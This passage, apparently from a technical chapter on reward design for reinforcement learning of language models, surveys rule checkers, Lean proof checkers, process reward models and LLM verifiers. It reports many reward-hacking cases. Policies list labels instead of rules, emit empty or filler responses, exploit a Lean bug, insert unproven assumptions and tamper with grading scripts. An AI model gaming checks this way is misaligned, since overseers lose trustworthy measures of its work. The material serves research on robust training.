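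Some errors come from the program that runs the tests. In a small experiment, Ray found that a checker passed 55% of wrong programs when it accepted any program that printed the expected text, regardless of what the function returned. Checking return values lowered this to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero.

### Format and constraint checks

A format check looks at the layout of a response and ignores its content. If the rule is that the answer must be in a box, then "1/2", "0.5", "one half" and "25" all pass when boxed. A syntax check likewise confirms only that text follows the grammar of a formal language. Ray tested such checks on requests to software tools written in JSON, a structured data format. A checker that only looked for the required fields accepted 87% of the wrong requests. This fell to 75% when it also checked the name of the tool, and to 37% when it also checked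 the values in the fields. The rate reached zero only after further checks for extra fields, duplicates and surrounding text.

Other rules check constraints in the user's instructions, such as a limit on how often a word may appear. *LIFT* (2026) reports training with a reward based only on such constraints, regardless of whether the response answered the question. A response scored 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times, which is nearly impossible in a long chapter but easy in a reply of a few words. During GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By step 390, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. With *LIFT*'s proposed reward, the median stayed above 380 words and no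 such short, high-scoring responses appeared.

### The rewards of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A format check is safer as a supplement, which is how DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two rules with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward came from matching answers in mathematics and running tests in programming. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between tags, separate from the answer. Suppose each reward is either 1 or 0. If all eight rollouts in the cyclist group follow the format, the format reward adds 1 to every score, and GRPO cancels it. The format reward therefore affects training only when rollouts in a group differ in whether they follow the format. If all eight answers are wrong and six rollouts follow the format, those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, so the policy learns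 only about format from that problem.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had observed that policies learn to hack these models during large-scale training, whether the models score whole solutions or single steps. Retraining the reward models in response would also take substantial computation and complicate the training process. DeepSeek-R1's later training stages did use learned rewards for general requests.

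The training set for DeepSeek-R1 suited rule-based grading. It had 26,000 mathematics problems with short answers, 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Multiple choice makes a subject easy to grade, but it also rewards guessing. With four options, a policy that only guesses is right a quarter of the time, and about 90% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. Every answer in such a group gets a nonzero advantage, but these advantages carry no information about the quality of the reasoning.

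### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles whose checker has a more basic flaw. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be correct, so the checker can't compare the response with one reference. It applies the submitted rule to the puzzle's trains and checks whether the rule gives the correct labels.

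A response that just lists the eastbound trains by name, as in "train 0 is eastbound", also produces the right labels. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

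GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 did so on only 1. GPT-5 Mini's total rose from 0 at the lowest reasoning effort to more than 80 at the highest. Some responses disguised the list as a rule whose conditions named specific cars. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR never took the shortcut.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so their classification is presumed. Two Olmo 3 models, whose RLVR training is public, used no shortcuts either, although a version with longer training used 13. The controlled experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the measured reward kept rising after about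 step 250 while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

Renaming closes this loophole but may leave others open. A response could describe each eastbound train by listing the colors and shapes of all its cars, which would still pass after renaming without explaining anything.

### Proof checkers

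A proof checker can grade a whole argument instead of its final answer. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, someone first translates the problem into a formal statement. The policy then writes a proof, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows. A careless translation can change the meaning of the problem without causing an error message. For example, Lean can prove that 1/2 equals 0.5 if the statement treats them as rational numbers. But if it treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, division rounds down and 1/2 equals 0. Subtracting natural numbers also never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

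The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement captures the intended problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for mismatches by running automatic checks on 13 released versions of five collections of Lean problems. These versions contain about 10,000 problems in total, counting copies. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration of a defect. The number of warnings isn't an error rate, because many warnings concern harmless code and the same problem can appear in several versions. Half of the 398 came from improper axioms in one collection. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if a file declares the desired result as an axiom, a policy can cite it instead of proving it.

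The defects cause errors in both directions. One statement had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a trivial proof was enough. Others were false as written and so could not be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two proof-writing models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. In training, an unprovable statement gives every rollout a reward of 0, however good the policy is.

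The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a similar case in program verification, where a model writes a program and a proof that it meets a specification. The model recognized that one specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The verifier then reported that every requirement was met. A separate audit in the training setup caught this. It checks that the specification is unchanged and that the proof contains no such assumptions, and a failed audit brings a penalty even if the verifier accepts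 the submission. In training runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell to 0.4% of submissions on one task and near zero on two others.

### Can a policy hack a rule?

Apart from software bugs, a compiler accepts only code that follows the rules of the language, and Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore right in a narrow sense when it says, "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." But a developer who rewards code for compiling wants code that does its job, and code can compile without doing it. The survey also says that models will find solutions that pass verification but fail to generalize.

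It matters whether the checker tests the goal or a proxy, a property that usually accompanies the goal but can occur without it. The train puzzles' checker tests a proxy, since correct labels usually come from a correct rule but can also come from a list. Word limits and small sets of unit tests are also proxies, as is answer matching if the goal is sound reasoning rather than just a correct answer. Optimizing a proxy is safe only while the policy can find the intended solution more easily than the alternatives. This fits the finding that shortcuts were most common on the hardest puzzles.

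Even a checker that tests for the intended goal must be free of bugs and protected from tampering by the policy. Ray tested how quickly simple search procedures would find flaws in checkers, without training a language model. With the faulty mathematics checker as the reward, one procedure reached an average reward of 0.97 while 15% of its responses were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of responses were correct. A policy that can run commands on a computer may also be able to change the tests or the scoring program. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluation of 13 leading models on tasks with tools, in which the models exploited the grading scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

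Some false positives are easier to exploit than others. A policy can exploit the checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 only if its answer is already within 0.01% of the correct one. But a list of labels passes the label checker on every train puzzle and requires no progress on the task. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of hacking as low for rule-based rewards. This is reasonable for short mathematical answers with well-tested extraction, but too optimistic for rule-based rewards in general, which also include format checks, sparse test suites and the label checker.

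### Tasks and problems that rules can't reach

Rule-based rewards require outputs that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that a dependable reward for writing is hard to build. A formal proof checker can help with proofs, but only after someone has correctly translated the problem into formal language. No comparable program exists for writing, since a rule can count the words in an essay but can't judge its argument.

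Rules also cannot check answers to many factual questions. Cheng and colleagues assembled training problems in six domains and used rules or code execution to check answers in five of them. For science, where answers are often phrases or explanations, they had to use a learned verifier. They kept 3,600 of their initial 232,000 science questions, partly because they filtered this domain more strictly to compensate for noisier data and a noisier verifier.

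The other limit is that some problems have a good checker but are too hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Increasing the group to 64 rollouts takes eight times the sampling compute and still leaves 53% of groups without a correct answer.

Unit tests could give partial credit by rewarding the share of tests passed. But in the average-speed example, the wrong formula $(a+b)/2$ would then earn points on every test where the two speeds are equal. *A Technical Survey* describes verifiable partial credit as an open problem, because the obvious way to get more detailed scores is to bring back a learned model with its own biases.

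Developers often remove the hardest problems instead. Cheng and colleagues ran a strong model 16 times on each problem and discarded those it never solved. They suspected that many of these were ambiguous, mislabeled or unsuitable for training. The filter saves computation, but a model can fail all 16 times because the problem is difficult, the reference answer is wrong or the checker rejects the correct answer. The filter therefore also removes sound problems that a better policy could eventually learn to solve.

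## Learned reward models that give a score

A learned reward model estimates quality from patterns in labeled examples instead of running a check, so it can score any response, including an essay, which a rule can't grade. It can also score partly correct responses to a problem that every rollout gets wrong, where a rule gives no signal. The score's reliability depends on the labels and on how hard training optimizes the policy against it.

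### Turning a language model into a scorer

At each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with a small new one, called a head, that outputs a single number. For a whole response they usually read this number at the final token, where the list reflects everything before it. (Reward models that judge in words keep the original last layer.)

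The new head starts with random parameters, so it needs training. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained the head alone for three passes over their data, then trained the whole model for one more pass at a hundredth of the learning rate.

The training labels are often preferences, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that response A is the preferred one:

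$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the labeler prefers a solution to the cyclist problem that reaches 24 over one that reaches 25, and the model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so $P$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, $P$ would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The gradient on each score is proportional to $1 - P$, which is 0.27 when the preferred response leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

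In a Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two responses' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore means that a response is probably better than one scoring 0.2 for the same prompt, but not that it is good. GRPO can use such scores because it also compares responses to the same prompt.

For reasoning tasks, developers can use right/wrong labels instead. A sigmoid squeezes the head's output into a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy

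$$L = -\left[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the response is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. This score has a meaning of its own, as an estimate of the probability that the response is correct. Answer matching can supply the labels.

### Scoring whole solutions or single steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Its training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy over all the steps. Scoring steps requires a rule for where each one ends. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, treats a blank line as the boundary and reads the score there.

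For the cyclist rollout that gets two steps right and then wrongly averages the speeds, a good outcome reward model gives the whole solution a low score, perhaps 0.1. A good process reward model scores the three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which shows that the error is in the third step.

Both kinds of reward model can also pick the best of several finished responses. Cheng and colleagues tested their process reward model on 1,024 answers per problem from a DeepSeek model. On the MATH collection of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer the reward model scored highest 62.6%.

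Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models beat outcome reward models at this kind of selection but not as rewards in reinforcement learning. They suspect that the training sets are too small, which makes the scores noisy on new responses. Selection is also an easier test because the reward model's scores don't change the answers, whereas in training the policy changes its responses to score higher.

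### Where step labels come from

The first large set of step labels was PRM800K, a 2023 dataset in which human annotators marked the correctness of each step in solutions to mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. Human labels are also too slow and expensive to collect again each time the policy changes.

Monte Carlo labeling replaces the annotator with sampling. A language model writes several continuations from a given step, and a program checks how many reach the reference answer. If 3 of 8 succeed, the step's soft label is 3/8 = 0.375, and its hard label is 1 because at least one succeeded. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that this method needs about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses.

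These labels are least reliable for early steps, because more of the solution is still unwritten. Suppose the model gets each remaining step right with probability 0.9 and never recovers from a mistake. A correct step then leads to the right answer 90% of the time with one step left, but only 35% of the time with ten steps left. Later mistakes therefore lower the label of a correct early step. The label is also noisy, since an estimate of 0.35 from eight sampled continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17.

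Hard labels can instead mark wrong steps as correct. If the model recovers from a wrong early step once in 20 attempts, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 34% of the time, and the wrong step gets a label of 1. Near the end of a solution, the model has fewer steps left in which to make a mistake after a correct step or recover from a wrong one.

More samples would reduce the noise, but the label would still measure the chance of success, not correctness. In the cyclist problem, "the ride out takes 2 hours" is correct, yet a policy that usually averages the speeds may reach 24 from there only a quarter of the time. The same sentence would get a higher label if a stronger model continued from it. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can also help, by ruling out an approach that doesn't work. Human labels have the opposite limitation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from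 Human Feedback* (2025) notes that labels for correctness don't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. For example, the step "60 km is 60,000 m" is correct but makes no progress.

Developers have built reward models on both ideas. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied open models from Skywork, which estimate the chance of success at each step, and one from Alibaba's Qwen team, which looks for the first wrong step. The paper found that policies exploited the two kinds in different ways.

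### Adding up step scores

A process reward model produces several scores per response, and the training algorithm has to combine them. The usual method in reinforcement learning is to add up the rewards that follow each action. With positive step scores, this favors long solutions over sound ones:

| Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
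| 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

The first solution contains a step that is almost certainly wrong, but it has the higher sum because it has more steps. The policy can raise the sum by adding filler steps, such as restating the problem or announcing what it will do next. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step score, which makes padding less effective but doesn't prevent it, since a filler step that scores above the average still adds to the total.

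Averaging the step scores within a response doesn't prevent padding either. Adding four more filler steps that each score 0.9 would raise the first solution's average from 0.70 to 0.80. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this problem with a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. During training, the reward and the number of steps rose together.

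PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the minimum, on the reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the four-step solution, the first three steps get 0.1 and the last gets 0, whereas summing would give them 2.8, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Filler can no longer raise the return. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

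$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

A small $T$ puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. With PURE's setting of $T = 0.1$, the reweighted scores add up to 0.10 for the four-step solution and 0.83 for the two-step one.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, with a reward model based on PRM800K. When they summed the scores for the reasoning steps, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. Summing favored reasoning steps that discuss how to approach a problem over those that attempt to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

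With the minimum rule, the same model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for answer matching, and it needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. On two other base models, the process reward scored 1.8 points higher than answer matching on one and 0.3 points lower on the other. The rule fixed the early collapse and made a learned reward competitive for a while. But these results come from the best checkpoint of each run. In the run with the mathematics model, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in every run that relied on the process reward alone.

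### Over-optimizing a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured this pattern for preference-based rewards. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. Gao and colleagues used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy and tracked the larger model's score, which they called the gold score.

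The gold score first rose with the proxy score and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted its path with a formula based on how far the policy had moved from its starting point:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and $\beta$ measures how quickly over-optimization sets in. Under this formula, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which raised the peak and moved it further out but didn't remove the decline. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked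 at almost the same KL divergence.

A model replaced human judges throughout, so these curves show how one model's score drifts from another's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their revised law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They tested the law by picking the best of several responses and by shifting the policy's probabilities toward high-scoring ones, both simpler than a long GRPO run.

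*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) gives a small example of over-optimization on a task where a program can check the answers. A policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When it was trained with PPO against a learned reward, without a KL penalty, its accuracy quickly fell to zero. Asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6, it produced a calculation that ended in 22 and received a reward of 3.3. Correct solutions to other puzzles received higher rewards, 6.0 and 8.9, but the reward model still gave wrong answers enough reward for the policy to settle on them.

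Newer and larger reward models still make exploitable mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open models pairs consisting of a good response and one written to exploit a known weakness. The models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. On hedge stripping, one kind of manipulation, a 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly only 21% of the time. The largest model, at 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of manipulation.

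### Process reward models as the main reward

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the score from a process reward model as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

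The Qwen model scores steps only on whether they contain errors, and that sentence contains none. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward for this run, which did not protect against a response with a single harmless step. PURE's later failures were similar, with responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." and sometimes no text at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't take into account that nothing follows.

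The Skywork run produced elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The 0.169 drop therefore probably reflects wording that the policy had learned to exploit.

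The other 57% of the gain survived a change of wording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero. The 43% figure comes from one reward model and one small policy, on problems that the policy could hardly ever solve. Training then has few correct solutions to reinforce, which makes hacking more likely than on easier problems.

Tiwari and colleagues tested reward models before training by searching for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, but the results didn't predict these failures. The best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, while the search failed on the Qwen model, whose average fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet the policy hacked the Qwen model faster than the Skywork one. A simpler test gave a better warning: deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average.

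Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, used the same Qwen reward model but multiplied the step scores to get one reward per response. They trained two policies on mathematics problems and compared the results with answer matching:

| Policy size and benchmark | Answer matching | Product of step scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
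| 7 billion, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% |

The larger policy gained nothing over answer matching, but it didn't collapse, so hacking isn't certain in every run of a given length. The Qwen model gave responses from the policy trained on the product an average score of 0.51, while a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, gave them only 0.03. The policy had evidently learned to raise its score from one reward model without learning to write good solutions.

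Agrawal and colleagues also found that the Qwen model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder collections, where many correct solutions got low scores. This limits the main benefit of learned scores for reasoning, which is to provide a signal on the hardest problems, where answer matching most often gives none.

Changing the reward model can change how a policy exploits it without preventing the exploitation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that began writing empty or extremely short responses around iteration 30. With a reward model trained without step labels, hacking began much later and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. In another variation, the policy stopped writing trivial responses but wrote its entire solution as one long step.

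The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video with software tools, using a process reward alongside the outcome reward. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated this.

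### Updating the reward model alongside the policy

A fixed reward model gets less reliable as training proceeds because the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. Continuing to train it on the policy's latest responses would help, but collecting new step labels for them would be impractical. PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, avoids step labels by using an implicit reward, the same kind of log-probability ratio that DPO produces. The reward model is itself a language model. A token's score is higher the more probable the token is under this model relative to a fixed reference model. The sum of the token scores, passed through a sigmoid, gives the predicted probability that the response is correct, so a sum of 1 gives 0.73. The reward model is trained with cross-entropy on labels that mark each response as right or wrong. *Free Process Rewards without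 Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this approach, found that adding Monte Carlo step labels brought no further improvement.

In each PRIME training step, the policy writes four responses per problem, and answer matching or unit tests grade them. PRIME then updates the reward model on these grades, computes the token scores, and adds the advantages from the token scores to the advantages from the grades. The reward model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first every token gets a score of 0.

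Cui and colleagues compared this with a reward model they had already trained on 500,000 additional responses. That model became steadily worse at telling the policy's right responses from its wrong ones when they kept it fixed, but its accuracy rose when they updated it. A reward model that started as a plain copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's own responses gave the best results. This supports the idea that how closely the reward model's training data matches the policy's responses matters more than how much data there is.

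After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the rule-based reward alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it needed about half the time. The gap was smaller in an outside comparison on the five mathematics benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, where the final PRIME model averaged 48.9% and two models trained from the same base with answer matching alone averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. Those models differed in their training data and other details, so this doesn't refute the controlled result, but it suggests that PRIME's advantage may be small once training is complete.

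PRIME also depends on rules. It needs a trusted grade for every response, both to update the reward model and as part of the reward. If the policy finds a wrong response that scores well, the next update can correct the score, but only because a rule has marked the response as wrong. The experiments therefore show that an updated reward model can distribute a rule's grade across the tokens of a response, but not that updating would keep a learned score reliable on essays or other tasks without a checker.

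The token scores may also be unreliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that PRIME uses the scores of a response's parts, but training fits only the score of the whole response. Scores of 2 and −1 for two steps fit a correct response exactly as well as −1 and 2, so the loss doesn't directly make the individual scores right.

### Ensembles and KL penalties

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues recommend this for process reward models because the two families they studied had different weaknesses, but they didn't train a policy against an ensemble. The scores of 0.51 and 0.03 in the *VeriGate* experiment are encouraging, since taking the lower one would have given the hacked responses almost no reward. However, that policy had trained against only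 one of the two models. Training against both would favor responses that both overrate, and a short, harmless opening might be one of them. The case for ensembles of process reward models therefore still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise the score reached at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty's effect was like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. PURE used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), and the policy still hacked the reward at step 270. PRIME used no KL penalty.

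A stronger penalty can keep the policy from going past the peak of the gold score, but the proxy score doesn't reveal where that peak is because it keeps rising. Choosing the penalty or when to stop training requires a separate measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing, such as accuracy on problems with known answers.

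## Language models as verifiers and rubric judges

Developers have to retrain a scalar reward model to change what it rewards. A language model that grades in words can follow instructions, so they can change its grading standard by putting a different reference answer or list of criteria in its prompt.

Language models do two distinct grading jobs. A verifier decides whether the final answer in a response matches a reference answer. A judge grades a response without a reference answer, using a rubric or principles that it writes itself. The cyclist problem can illustrate both:

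| | Verifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's task | Find the average speed | Explain to a student why the average speed isn't 25 km/h |
| Input | The reference answer (24 km/h), the policy's final answer ("twenty-four km per hour") and often the question | The task, the whole response and a list of criteria |
| Output | "Equivalent" or "not equivalent", which becomes 1 or 0 | "Met" or "not met" for each criterion, or one overall score |

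The verifier has the easier job because it only decides whether two expressions mean the same thing, without solving the problem or assessing the reasoning. It can therefore accept answers such as "one half", which rule checkers reject. Gupta and Joshi note that developers either prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train a specialized one.

### Rule checkers and model verifiers compared

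*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rule checkers make mistakes, then tested whether training with a more accurate verifier produces a better policy. The researchers collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

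Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, so a recall of 80% means a false-negative rate of 20%. On responses from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, every rule checker had a precision of at least 98%, but recall varied widely:

| Rule checker | Recall, four mathematics sets | Recall, science set |
|---|---|---|
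| Verl (mostly string matching) | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 86–95% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 88–95% | 47% |

The checkers rejected correct answers from strong reasoning models more often than those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to these problems can take many forms. For example, on a question that asked for an angle, one checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

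Model verifiers can do better on the same responses. The 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier, trained specifically for this job, accepted 96–98% of the correct mathematics responses with a precision of at least 98%. A reasoning model of the same size without that training accepted only 72–78%, fewer than Math-Verify, because it overthought simple cases.

For the training experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore let Math-Verify check each answer first and used a model only to recheck the rejected ones. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO. The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, with the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks in the first two rows and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in the last:

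| Training problems | Before training | Rule alone | Rule, then an existing model | Rule, then a newly fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

The existing model was the untrained reasoning model in the first row and general-verifier in the other two. Both models recovered correct answers that the rule had rejected, and the policy improved by 2 to 4 points more than with the rule alone. The gain was largest in science, where the rule missed the most correct answers.

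### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues made the new verifier by fine-tuning the same off-the-shelf reasoning model on about 20,000 examples in which the model's own verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning improved it by the usual measures, raising precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62% on responses that Math-Verify had rejected.

During training on DeepScaleR, however, the reward from this verifier jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The policy had learned to give final answers with no mathematical content that the verifier accepted, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The two rewards also diverged on the other training sets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science problems.

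The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it consisted of genuine attempts at the problems. A verifier can grade such attempts accurately and still accept text that ordinary responses never contain.

A run without hacking doesn't prove that a verifier is safe, either. The untrained reasoning model caused no visible problems on DeepScaleR, yet it accepted many wrong answers in a separate test designed to mislead verifiers. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover these errors. Larger verifiers usually did better on this test, but not always. A general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the misleading answers on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

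The most robust verifiers were discriminative, meaning they give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. One of them, xVerify, has 3 billion parameters and accepted very few of the misleading answers. When Huang and colleagues used it in training on DeepScaleR, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3% when trained with the rule alone.

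Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why a discriminative verifier like xVerify might be harder to hack. A generative verifier writes its reasoning before the verdict, and text in the response can mislead that reasoning. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both reasons are plausible, but xVerify also differed from the hacked verifier in size and training data, and there was only one such training run. Skipping the written reasoning can't be enough by itself to prevent hacking, because the process reward models that policies hacked quickly don't write any reasoning either. Unlike them, xVerify had a reference answer to compare the response with.

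### Answers that are mathematical objects

Most mathematics training sets use answers that are numbers or short expressions, partly because rules can check them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers have many equivalent forms, so the rule-based checker Math-Verify can reject a correct formula because its index is called $m$ rather than $n$, as in the reference answer.

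To compare verifiers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, asked people to judge which verifier was right, and kept the 168 cases on which two annotators agreed. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either DeepScaleR or the Principia Collection, using three verifiers. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across benchmarks whose answers were mathematical objects, multiple-choice options or numbers.

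| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Average after training on DeepScaleR | Average after training on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
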